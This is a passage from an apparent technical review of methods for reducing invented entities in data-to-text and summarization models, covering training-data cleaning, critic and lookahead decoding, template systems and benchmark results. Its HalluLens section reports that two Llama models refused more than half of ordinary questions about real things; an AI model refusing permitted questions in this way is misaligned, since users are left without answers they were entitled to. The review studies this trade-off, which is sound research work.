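| Standard | 41.77 | 79.75 | 45.02 | 55.28 | 4.20% | 13.8 |
| Flagged words deleted | 34.66 | 80.90 | 42.48 | 53.27 | 0.74% | 12.0 |
| Flagged words labelled | 41.56 | 79.00 | 46.40 | 56.16 | 1.43% | 14.6 |

Both treatments reduced flagged words, from about six in every ten sentences to one in every eleven with deletion and one in every five with labelling. Deletion lowered BLEU by seven points and recall by 2.5 points. Labelling barely lowered BLEU and had the highest recall of all the systems compared. The three-branch model is also larger (55 million parameters against 41 million) and took twice as long to train. Extra branches alone are unlikely to explain its result, since an earlier system with several branches but no labels had a rate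 of 7.98%.

Two biographies from the test set, those of Christy Mihos and Polina Miller, illustrate the differences. The table for Mihos describes him as a member of the Massachusetts Turnpike Commission, and Miller is a gymnast.

| Training method | Description of Mihos | Description of Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Former member of the Massachusetts House of Representatives | Russian artistic gymnast |
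| Flagged words deleted | American politician | (the sentence ends after "is a") |
| Flagged words labelled | Former member of the Massachusetts Turnpike Commission | Russian gymnast |

The standard model gave Mihos a seat that the table doesn't mention. The model trained on shortened texts avoided that error by including less detail. Its unfinished sentence about Miller is predictable, because deleting a phrase from the end of a reference text can leave a sentence that stops at "is a", and the model learns to imitate such sentences.

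Wan and Bansal tried to avoid such damage in news summaries. If an article mentions only "Arteta", their program shortens "Mikel Arteta" in the summary to match. If the article has no similar name, the program removes the unsupported entity and the words that depend on it grammatically.

### A small allowance for flagged words

Rebuffel and colleagues also varied the branch weights when writing, with the fluency branch fixed at 0.5:

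| Content weight | Hallucination weight | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 38.90 | 80.37 | 44.96 | 55.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 41.56 | 79.00 | 46.40 | 56.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 42.68 | 72.99 | 45.81 | 53.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 22.64 | 53.92 | 32.96 | 36.55 |

Switching the hallucination branch off gave the highest precision of these four settings, but a weight of 0.1 raised F1 from 55.29 to 56.16. Rebuffel and colleagues attribute the gain to greater freedom of expression, but false alarms could also explain it. About one in five flagged words was supported, and the content branch never trained on those words, so switching off the hallucination branch also suppresses some correct content.

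The gain is small and may be smaller than the table shows. The paper presents the table as validation results, but the scores in the second row are identical to the test scores. The appendix lists a validation F1 of 55.95 for that setting, which would reduce the gain to 0.66 points. More importantly, the allowance has to stay small, since precision fell by six points when the weight went from 0.1 to 0.2.

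### What people thought of the texts

The percentage of flagged words comes from the same labelling program that prepared the training data, so it doesn't count errors the program misses. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore asked people to rate descriptions of 300 tables. Coverage here is the number of table cells a description expresses.

| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Fully factual | Coverage |
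|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 98.7% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Flagged words deleted | 93.5% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Flagged words labelled | 99.6% | 76.6% | 4.46 |
| An earlier system with the highest BLEU | 97.4% | 55.0% | 4.45 |

The ratings confirm that deletion removes more errors and that labelling preserves more content. They also show that the program missed some errors. The model trained with deletion averaged 0.09 flagged words per description, so at most about 9% of its descriptions contained a flagged word, but raters found a factual problem in 14%. Such misses are likely because the scoring method treats a word as partly supported if it often accompanies the table's values, and a model tends to guess those same words.

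Rebuffel and colleagues conclude that deletion is the wrong solution, but their figures support it for some uses. Per 100 descriptions, deletion produced about 10 fewer with factual problems than labelling did, but left out about 39 more table cells. If both methods produce acceptably fluent text, a developer who considers one flawed description worse than four omitted cells should prefer deletion. The raters did not see the standard model's output on WikiBio, so the human evaluation does not measure how much either method improved on that model.

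They did rate it on ToTTo, a dataset that pairs selected cells of Wikipedia tables with sentences. Rebuffel and colleagues deliberately trained on the uncleaned sentences, although a cleaned version exists. Labelling did best, with 55.9% of its texts fully factual, compared with 50.0% for deletion and 20.6% for the standard model. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 34, which suggests a sample of 34 texts and a difference of only two between labelling and deletion. Raters found a much larger difference in fluency, judging 91.2% of the texts at least mostly fluent with labelling and 29.4% with deletion.

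### One label for a whole example

A year earlier, Filippova (2020) used a simpler form of labelling in *Controlled Hallucinations*, giving each WikiBio example a single score for how much unsupported text it contained. She tried two ways of calculating the score.

The word-overlap score is the share of distinct words in the reference text that do not occur in the table. Kian Emadi's sentence has 14 distinct words, counting punctuation marks as words. Only "kian", "emadi" and "track" are in his table, so the sentence scores 1 − 3/14 = 0.79. Harmless words such as "is" and "a" raise the score as much as "british" does.

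The other score compares two models, one that uses the table and one that uses only the preceding words. Suppose the table lists a person's profession as writer and the text contains "is a french writer". After "is a", the model with the table assigns a high probability to "writer", while the other model leaves some probability for any nationality and so assigns a higher probability to "french" than the first model does. The score is the share of words that the model with the table predicts incorrectly and to which the model without it assigns a higher probability. This method accepts reasonable inferences. A text calling Ozren Nedoklan a footballer and manager scored zero because the table listed his clubs and years as a manager, but not his occupation.

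Filippova divided the scores into five bands and put a tag for its band at the start of each input. The model trained on every example and learned what kind of text went with each tag. For new texts, the input always carried the tag for the cleanest band. Three people rated each description in a sample of 200.

| Training method | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
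| Standard | 41.0 | 75.9 | 42.0 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Cleanest 20% only | 31.9 | 76.3 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Word-overlap tag | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.9 | 76% | 4.3 |
| Two-model tag | 36.1 | 78.5 | 40.3 | 66% | 4.5 |

Training only on the cleanest 20% of the data barely improved precision and lowered recall by more than four points. The tags made many more descriptions faithful and, with the two-model score, did not reduce coverage.

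Filippova did not train a model on a random 20%, so the poor result may come from the smaller dataset, the choice of examples, or both. The 20% she kept still had about 117,000 pairs, roughly nine times as many as the cleanest 5% of WikiPerson, where selection worked well. The difference between the models probably matters more than the number of pairs, because the WikiPerson model, BART, was pretrained on other text, while Filippova's LSTM had to learn English from WikiBio.

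A model trained with tags on whole examples also needs enough clean examples to learn from. When Rebuffel and colleagues applied the word-overlap tag to the uncleaned ToTTo data, only 32.4% of the generated texts were fully factual, and some were little more than table cells copied in sequence.

### Removing whole sentences from news summaries

Filtering looks much better in the study by Nan and colleagues. They fine-tuned BART on three news datasets, first in their original form and then with summary sentences containing unsupported entities removed. If such a sentence was the whole summary, they removed the article too.

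| Dataset | Training pairs kept | Entity precision before | Entity precision after | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 93% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| XSum | 66% | 93.6% | 98.2% | 45.6 | 45.4 |

On XSum, the summaries included 79.6% of the reference entities, down slightly from 80.3%, so the model did not achieve its higher precision by avoiding names.

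Three conditions favoured filtering here. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the others grammatical, whereas deleting single words can make a sentence ungrammatical. Filtering kept most of the pairs, which it would not do on WikiBio. BART also already produced fluent English.

The evaluation also favoured filtering, because Nan and colleagues removed unsupported entities from the test summaries too, so a model lost no ROUGE points for leaving such entities out. With uncleaned references, filtering can lower ROUGE more. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* reports that, with the size of the XSum training set held fixed, a larger share of noisy examples raised ROUGE and lowered the number of factual entities. The entity check used by Nan and colleagues ignored dates and numbers, which can be written in many ways and are therefore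 hard to match reliably, so the near-perfect precision figures do not cover them.

### What later work kept

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and later researchers kept both approaches. One compromise leaves unsupported words in the text but does not train the model to produce them. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) multiply each word's contribution to the training objective by 1 if a checker considers the word factual and by 0 if not. In Emadi's sentence, the model would still read "british" before learning to predict "track", but it would not be trained to predict "british".

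On 50 XSum articles, the average percentage of human judgements that called a summary factual rose from 37.4 to 46.5. Ignoring whole summaries with a high training loss raised it only to 39.1. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) suggests that such differences arise because a 20-word summary may have only three or four wrong words, which an average over the whole summary hides. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) still uses masking, and applies it to noisy words of all kinds in the training data of large language models.

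Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, compared filtering directly with tags like Fillippova's. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on news summaries in 45 languages, using an entailment model to decide which reference summaries the articles supported. On average, only 41% passed. People then judged whether everything in a generated summary came from the article. The results depended on how the researchers chose which saved version of each model to use:

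| Training method | Version with the best ROUGE | Version with the best entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 44% | 47% |
| All examples, with tags | 49% | 47% |
| Supported examples only | 46% | 52% |

Filtering produced the best result overall, but tags did better when versions were chosen by ROUGE. Among the versions with the best ROUGE, the average entailment score was 64.4 with all the data, 72.2 with the filtered data and 69.6 in a control run with a random selection of the same size. Two-thirds of the improvement from filtering therefore came from training on fewer examples, regardless of which ones.

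To test how much to remove, Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, trained BART on five datasets after deleting either the sentences with an unsupported entity or the whole examples containing them. The middle columns give the share of generated texts with at least one unsupported entity, this time counting dates and numbers as entities.

| Dataset | No deletion | Sentences deleted | Examples deleted | Examples left after deleting whole examples |
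|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.1% | 37.1% | 245 of 3,568 |
| MedEasi (medical text) | 35.7% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 857 of 1,397 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% | 18,229 of 20,000 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% | 187,465 of 287,113 |
| XSum | 76.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 110,745 of 204,045 |

Deleting sentences helped on all five datasets, while deleting whole examples made ASSET worse and hardly helped on CNN/DailyMail. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The result on XSum may be weak because the starting model had already been trained on the uncleaned data.

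A newer alternative penalizes flagged words during training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four language models write summaries and used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful phrases. They trained the baseline only on summaries with no marks, which amounts to a hard rejection of the rest. The other versions also used the marked summaries, for example by adding a loss of −log(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the model's probability for that word. This loss approaches zero as the word becomes unlikely, so it has less effect on the model.

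For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of chat conversations, the penalty raised a five-point consistency score from 4.58 to 4.75. GPT-4o both flagged the words and assigned that score, but a separate metric also improved, from 0.900 to 0.918. Another version minimised log p, which has no lower limit, and giving it a large weight left the model unable to write coherent text. Developers who penalise flagged words in training therefore need a penalty that levels off.

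Cleaning by hand can avoid the damage that automatic deletion does. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two medical experts mark unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. The experts found 286, and the researchers removed or replaced each one. Llama 2 70B made 1.55 unsupported statements per summary when fine-tuned on the cleaned summaries, compared with 2.60 when fine-tuned on the originals, and it omitted no more key facts than before (3.73 against 3.77). Marking the summaries took each expert 36 hours. GPT-4, given no examples, made 0.45 unsupported statements per summary, so on this task a stronger model helped more than cleaner training data.

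## WebNLG: steering the generator or rejecting its output

Cleaning or labelling the training text helps only developers who can retrain the generator. Developers with a finished generator can instead check the text during generation and act on the result. Researchers have tried this on WebNLG, where each input contains one to seven facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "A-Rosa Luna | power type | MTU Friedrichshafen" for a river cruise ship.

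The soft approach lowers the probability of words that don't seem to match the data. The hard approach has a language model write a sentence with blanks in place of names, rejects the sentence if the blanks are wrong, and otherwise has a program fill in the names.

### A critic for every next word

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, added a second model, the critic, to a BART generator fine-tuned on WebNLG. The critic is a classifier that reads the data and the text so far and estimates the probability that they match. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next word, given that the text matches the data, is proportional to

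(critic's probability of a match if this word comes next) × (generator's probability for the word)

The two factors come from separate models, so the generator needs no retraining. In practice, Lango and Dušek add a weight λ and work with logarithms:

score = ln(generator's probability) + λ × ln(critic's probability)

Suppose the generator has written that the drummer Michael Dahlquist came "from", and the next word is either "California" or "Seattle". With made-up probabilities, the choice depends on λ as follows (the last three columns give the score as a product instead of a sum of logarithms):

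| Next word | Generator | Critic | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.60 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.284 | 0.03 |
| Seattle | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.292** | **0.27** |

Lango and Dušek used λ = 0.25 on WebNLG, which gives the critic little influence. If the generator assigns one word twice the probability of another, the critic must assign the second word more than 16 times the probability of the first to reverse their ranking. With λ = 1, more than twice the probability is enough.

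To save time, the critic scores only the generator's five most likely next words. The critic's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over the first five words of a text, because it is unreliable when the text is very short. If all five candidates are wrong, the system still writes one of them.

### Training the critic on synthetic errors

Training the critic requires texts that match their data and texts that do not. Every beginning of a reference text serves as a matching example. To create the mismatched examples, Lango and Dušek tried five ways of introducing errors and trained a separate critic on each. The table shows an example of each kind for the A-Rosa Luna, along with the results on WebNLG. Five experts marked major hallucinations (facts that the data do not support) in the output for 100 inputs. The entailment column gives the share of all test outputs that passed Dušek and Kasner's check.

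| Source of the synthetic errors | Example | Major hallucinations | Passed entailment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no critic) | – | 40% | 84.1% | 45.1 |
| Random words | "The A-Rosa operated" | 30% | 85.5% | 45.5 |
| Random words and whole sentences | "The Cruises Luna is" | 29% | 86.8% | 44.9 |
| Likely words from a model that has not seen the data | "The A-Rosa Luna powers" | 29% | 85.9% | 45.4 |
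| Likely words from the generator | "The A-Rosa Luna is supplied" | 37% | 83.4% | 45.4 |
| The generator's own full texts | "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" | 37% | 83.9% | 45.6 |

The critics trained on the crudest errors performed best, and the last example suggests why. The ship really is 125.8 metres long, and the phrase counts as an error only because the reference text mentions the engine first. A fine-tuned generator often writes correct text that differs from the reference, so a critic trained on its output learns to penalise correct wording.

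The best three critics prevented major hallucinations in 10 or 11 of the 100 texts. The sample is small, but the entailment check on the full test set also shows an improvement. The critic trained on random words helped most with inputs of five or more facts, where it lowered the rate by 20 percentage points. The share of texts with an omission also fell, from 25% to 20%, so the critic didn't achieve this by leaving facts out.

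That critic changed 66% of all outputs, removing and adding about 4.5 words per text on average. Most of those changes can't have corrected a major hallucination, so the penalty also affected a lot of text that was already acceptable. It did no visible harm, as the share of texts with awkward or ungrammatical wording fell from 20% to 17%. Even with the critic, 30% of the texts contained an unsupported fact, far too many for a system that publishes without review.

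Results were less consistent on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations in which each utterance comes with the facts it expresses. With λ = 1, the critic trained on random words raised the share of outputs passing the entailment check from 74.8% to 79.6%, but BLEU fell from 11.7 to 9.7. The critic trained on random words and sentences left BLEU about the same but raised the pass rate to only 75.4%, and the other three critics lowered the pass rate.

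Lango and Dušek warn that the method may work less well when the training data are noisy. WikiBio would be a difficult case, because its reference texts would train the critic to treat unsupported additions as matching the data.

### TWEAK: scoring the rest of the sentence too

A critic that reads only the text so far may act too late. Nothing in "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the" is false yet, even if the generator is about to name the wrong band. Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, developed a method called TWEAK that looks ahead:

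1. The system keeps several partial texts at once, as in ordinary beam search, and considers possible next words for each.
2. For every candidate, the generator quickly writes a possible ending by always taking the most likely next word.
3. A verification model estimates how well the data support the part already written and the possible ending.
4. The system keeps the candidates with the highest combined scores.

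The combined score is

log-probability of the text so far + α × [w × support for the written part + (1 − w) × support for the ending]

In the main version, w is the share of the text already written. After 6 of 20 words, w is 0.3, so the ending counts for 70% of the support score. The weight α plays the same role as λ for the critic. Raising α usually made texts more faithful but less similar to the reference texts.

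Qiu and colleagues first used a general entailment model for verification, then trained their own verifier. To create the training data, they had a language model alter one fact in a WebNLG input and rewrite the description to match. In one example, the fact that Dublin is Ireland's largest city becomes a statement that Dublin is the capital. That is true, but the verifier learns to count it as unsupported because it doesn't follow from the original fact. The trained verifier also compares the text with each fact separately, whereas the entailment model reads all the facts as one passage.

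The table gives WebNLG results for two generators. FactKB is a trained measure of factual consistency that needs no reference text, and BERTScore measures how close a text is in meaning to the reference.

| Generator | Method | FactKB | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Beam search | 28.9 | 54.2 | 94.35 |
| BART | TWEAK with entailment model | 30.5 | 51.6 | 94.19 |
| BART | TWEAK with trained verifier | 31.3 | 53.1 | 94.25 |
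| T5 | Beam search | 31.3 | 58.9 | 94.86 |
| T5 | TWEAK with entailment model | 32.7 | 51.7 | 94.19 |
| T5 | TWEAK with trained verifier | 33.3 | 57.3 | 94.68 |

With the trained verifier, TWEAK gained 2.24 FactKB points and lost 0.14 BERTScore points on average. A FactKB score does not translate into a number of errors, so the human comparison on 127 inputs is easier to interpret. In that comparison, TWEAK was modestly more faithful than beam search and slightly less readable. Where graders saw a difference, they judged TWEAK's text more faithful 59% of the time and more readable 46% of the time.

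The paper also reports an average gain of 7.17 points of FactKB and a loss of only 0.32 points of BERTScore on two datasets that the verifier had not trained on, but these figures come from different versions of TWEAK. The gain is for the most faithful version in each test, and the loss is for the version with the highest BERTScore. The most faithful versions lost 2.3 points of BERTScore on average and about 14 points of BLEU.

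TWEAK can prevent errors that a comparison of names would miss. One WebNLG input describes the footballer Aleksandr Chumakov, who played for FC Torpedo Moscow and the Soviet national team. Beam search wrote that the club was "affiliated with" the national team, a relation missing from the data even though both names appear there. TWEAK made the same mistake when it used the entailment model. The trained verifier gave the phrase a low support score before the sentence was complete, and the system generated different wording.

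The price of looking ahead is time, since the generator has to draft an ending for every candidate at every step.

### ASPIRO: a template with no names in it

With a critic or TWEAK, the generator still writes every name itself, so it can misspell a name or replace it with a more familiar one. A template prevents this because a program inserts the names exactly as they appear in the data. In *ASPIRO*, Vejvar and Fujimoto (2023) had language models write one template sentence for each relation, with placeholders for the names. For the fact "World Trade Center | architect | Minoru Yamasaki", a suitable template is "OBJECT is the architect of SUBJECT", which the program can reuse for any other building.

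ASPIRO produces each template in four steps:

1. The prompt gives a language model one or two facts with the same relation and asks for a sentence.
2. A program checks that the template contains SUBJECT exactly once, OBJECT exactly once, and no other placeholder, such as AUTHOR.
3. If the template fails, the program rejects it. The model receives the rejected template, a description of the error and the original instructions, and tries again, up to five times.
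4. The program compares the accepted template with the name of the relation, using PARENT. If the score is below 0.7, a language model reviews the template and suggests a new version, and the program keeps whichever version scores higher.

The exact rule in step 2 covers only the placeholders. The instructions for step 4 ban all other named entities, but many templates never reach that step, and the ban relies on a language model's judgement. "OBJECT designed SUBJECT in New York" would therefore pass step 2, and the program would then describe every building as being in New York.

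A developer could close this gap by running an entity recogniser on the template as well. Almost any name in a template is an error, except where the relation itself contains a name, such as a team's FIFA ranking. The check would therefore be simpler than one on finished text, because it would not have to match names against the data and aliases could not cause false alarms.

### How often a retry helped

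Vejvar and Fujimoto compared two prompts by counting the faulty templates each produced for the 4,299 relations in DART, a large collection that includes WebNLG. The older "sentence" prompt asks for an ordinary sentence about the real entities, and a program then replaces their names with placeholders to make a template. This fails if the model has altered a name. The newer "template" prompt asks for the placeholders directly.

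| First model | Prompt | Faulty at first | After one retry by GPT-4 | After up to five retries by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | sentence | 719 (16.7%) | 351 (8.2%) | 239 (5.6%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | sentence | 996 (23.2%) | 784 (18.2%) | 497 (11.6%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | template | 194 (4.5%) | 58 (1.3%) | 80 (1.9%) |
| text-davinci-003 | template | 94 (2.2%) | 24 (0.6%) | 25 (0.6%) |

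Retries removed between half and three-quarters of the faulty templates, but changing the prompt had a larger effect. Switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to the template prompt cut its faults from 996 to 194 without retries, while five retries with the old prompt left 497.

The result also depended on which model made the new attempts. On Rel2Text, a smaller dataset with 226 relations in its test set, text-davinci-003 wrote 21 faulty templates with the sentence prompt. After five further attempts by the same model, 21 were still faulty. When GPT-3.5 Turbo made the new attempts instead, the number fell to 11.

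Retrying did not help on WebNLG. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 79 faulty templates for 354 relations (22%), and 79 were still faulty after five retries. Most of them lacked the object. The models ran at temperature 0, choosing the most likely word each time, so a retry differed from the previous attempt mainly because the prompt now mentioned the error. That may explain why some mistakes recurred, although the same model at the same setting corrected half of its faults on DART.

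These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones should make far fewer mistakes with placeholders. But no number of retries guarantees a valid template, so a system also needs a fallback. Vejvar and Fujimoto consider a backup template essential in production, though they did not use one in their experiments.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes a system with a simple fallback. A language model writes rules in Python, each of which turns certain combinations of facts into text. Given a new input, the program applies the rule that covers the most facts, then looks for another rule for the facts that remain. If it finds none, it prints the subject, relation and object in a row, which is clumsy but adds nothing that isn't in the data, as in "A-Rosa Luna power type MTU Friedrichshafen".

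### Why rejection costs little here

ASPIRO's rule avoids the false alarms that make it risky to reject texts on an entity check. Counting placeholders requires no judgement, and aliases and spelling variants don't affect the count. The rule rejects a good sentence that mentions the subject twice, but the model can nearly always write an equally good one that mentions it once.

Replacing rejected output is also cheap. Vejvar and Fujimoto estimated that, at 2023 prices, writing all the DART templates with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the sentence prompt would cost $0.46, or $2.76 if every template needed all five retries. For WebNLG, five rounds of retries increased the running time from about 6 to 17 minutes.

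The system does its rejecting and retrying once per relation rather than once per text, so it can finish before anyone requests a text. DART, for example, has 82,191 inputs but only 4,299 relations. A person could also read all 354 WebNLG templates before anyone uses them. The critic has to score up to five words at every step of every text, and nobody can review its decisions in advance.

The expected-cost rule clearly favours rejection here, because a flag is almost certainly right and a replacement costs a fraction of a cent. The case for rejection is weaker for a finished text about a single customer, because the check is uncertain and the replacement serves only one reader.

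### What templates lose in fluency

Inserting values verbatim protects them from errors but also preserves their original format. The data give the A-Rosa Luna's length as "125800.0 (millimetres)". The human writer converted this to 125.8 metres, but a template would print the original figure. The architect template produces "Minoru Yamasaki is the architect of World Trade Center", without "the" before the building's name. An example sentence in the older ASPIRO prompt reads "First Clearing is located at On NYS 52 1 Mi. Youngsville." Templates for single facts also produce a series of short sentences that still need joining.

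People notice the difference. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people rated English descriptions of WebNLG and Wikidata facts from 1 to 7. The table includes two systems built on handwritten rules and the overall winner.

| System | How it writes | No omissions | No additions | Grammar | Fluency |
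|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.44 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a paraphrase | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.09 | 5.07 |
| SaarLST | Prompted language models | 5.89 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 5.98 |

The first system, which Lapalme (2024) presents in *pyrealb at the GEM’24 Data-to-text Task*, runs quickly on an ordinary laptop. It scored close to the best systems on accuracy but came last on grammar and fluency. On the WebNLG inputs, its score for additions was not significantly different from the score of a system that included GPT-4 (5.47 against 5.62), but its grammar score was 1.5 points lower.

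The accuracy ratings probably understate how faithful the rules are. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that unnatural wording may have affected people's accuracy ratings, and four language-model judges ranked pyrealb higher than people did on both accuracy measures. The human raters also gave WebNLG's human-written texts only 5.05 for avoiding additions, lower than pyrealb's score on the same inputs.

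One remedy is to have a language model polish the text. Mille, Sabry and Belz (2024), in *DCU-NLG-Small at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, used a small T5 model to paraphrase the output of their rules. Their grammar score was 0.65 points above pyrealb's, but their score for additions was 0.93 points lower, the worst in the competition. The two systems have different rules, so the paraphrasing may not account for the whole gap, but it can change names that the rules had inserted correctly. A developer who adds this step should recheck the entities and publish the unpolished text if any have changed.

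### What templates cannot prevent

The template "SUBJECT is the architect of OBJECT" passes ASPIRO's exact rule, but it can produce "World Trade Center is the architect of Minoru Yamasaki". The rule doesn't check what the sentence means, and a ban on names wouldn't either. A template could also add a claim that involves no entity, such as by calling every architect "famous".

Vejvar and Fujimoto used a trained metric that compares a text with the reference to estimate how common such errors are. On 2,947 single facts from DART, text-davinci-003's templates received an average contradiction score of 17.0% with the sentence prompt and 4.7% with the template prompt. Up to five retries by GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the first figure to 14.0% and left the second unchanged. Retrying removes the faults the rule detects, so it can do little to correct a well-formed sentence with the wrong meaning.

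An error in a template appears in every text that uses the relation. That makes the error more harmful if nobody notices it, but also easier to find and correct, because one edit to the template fixes all the texts.

Handwritten rules also do worse on new relations. Pyrealb's score for avoiding additions fell from 5.47 on WebNLG relations to 5.00 on the new Wikidata ones, and its grammar score fell from 4.69 to 4.18. Most systems based on language models scored about the same or higher on the new relations.

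### Retrieving examples by relation

The winning system, SaarLST, combines the fluency of a language model with an idea from templates, that the wording of a fact depends mostly on its relation and not on the names. To choose examples for the prompt, Jobanputra and Demberg (2024, *TeamSaarLST at the GEM’24 Data-to-text Task*) first tried an ordinary retriever, which looks for training examples with a similar meaning. It mostly found examples with similar names, which were little help in wording the facts.

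They replaced it with a symbolic retriever, a program that indexes the training data by relation and returns the examples that share the most relations with the input and have a similar number of facts. One test input lists Baked Alaska's country as France, its region as New York and its ingredient as Christmas pudding. The retriever looks for other examples with a country, a region and an ingredient, whatever the dish. If no relation matches, as with 130 of the WebNLG inputs, it returns random examples with the same number of facts.

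The system also includes a hard rejection with a fallback. It accepts an answer from its main model, Mixtral, only if the description appears between two specified markers. Mixtral failed this check on almost 800 of 1,800 inputs, and for those the system used the answer from a second model, Command-R. The check covers only format, so it must have rejected many accurate descriptions. This probably did little harm, because Command-R was nearly as good. An annotator who rated both models on 40 difficult inputs found no additions in 39 of Mixtral's texts and 38 of Command-R's, although Command-R omitted something in five texts and Mixtral in one.

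The Baked Alaska facts are false on purpose. The competition included counterfactual inputs, in which the organisers had swapped entities, and fictional ones with made-up names. Both reveal whether a system follows the data or its memory. The average ratings for avoiding additions were:

| System | True facts | Swapped entities | Made-up entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
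| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |

Pyrealb's ratings barely changed, because a rule inserts "1961" as the birth year whether the data give it for Lady Gaga or Barack Obama. SaarLST's ratings fell by about half a point when the data contradicted what its models had learned. DipInfo-UniTo, which also combines rules with a language model, did better than SaarLST on those inputs and worse on the made-up entities.

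Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) later analysed the ratings in *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task* and credited symbolic retrieval with substantially reducing hallucinations. The competition results can't confirm this, because the competition did not include the same language models without the retriever. Jobanputra and Demberg compared the two retrievers directly on only 20 inputs. They also acknowledged a "reliability gap", since even the best system scored below 6 out of 7 for both omissions and additions on inputs of only two to seven facts.

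## Long-form answers: invented entities when there is no input table

If someone asks a chatbot about the drummer Michael Dahlquist without supplying a table, the model answers from what it learned in training. The answer may name dozens of people, places and dates. Entity-set comparison can't check them, because the only input is the question. A checker has to look up each entity elsewhere, usually on the web.

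A program can read a whole table, so any entity missing from the table is unsupported. No search covers everything that is true, so a failed search is weaker evidence that an entity is invented, especially on obscure subjects. Suppose 10% of the names in an answer are invented and a search never finds them. If the search also misses 2% of the genuine names, 85% of the names it fails to find are invented (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02)). If it misses 30% of the genuine names, that share falls to 27%.

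Finding that a name exists doesn't show that the answer uses it correctly, either. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Murakami and the prize both exist, so the checker has to establish whether the name is right in that sentence.

### Questions about things that do not exist

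Bang and colleagues made checking easier by asking models about invented entities. For their HalluLens tests, they mixed words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then used databases to confirm that the new names did not exist. One question is about the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and kept only names that a web search did not find. The database check is more reliable, since a small shop can exist without appearing in search results.

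An answer counts as a false acceptance if the model treats an invented entity as real. The table shows each model's false acceptance rate next to its results on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Refused real questions | Answered real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% | 32% |
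| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% | 17% |

These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The trade-off between rejecting false names and answering questions about real things is more likely to last. The two Llama models rejected most of the false names, but they also refused more than half of the questions about real things. A model that refused every question would have a false acceptance rate of zero, just as a text that names no entities would get no flags from an entity check.

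### Why models guess

In data-to-text generation, noisy reference texts are one cause of invented entities, because they train a generator to state facts that its table lacks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model answering from memory will make false statements even if all its training text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a classifier that has to sort a mixture of half valid statements and half errors. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements, the two error rates are related by

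share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share that the classifier gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the language it is learning. Ordinary training to predict text tends to make δ small. The middle term is also small for a fact like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the classifier can't distinguish the right date from the others. Its error rate can then approach 1/2, which puts the model's error rate close to 1.

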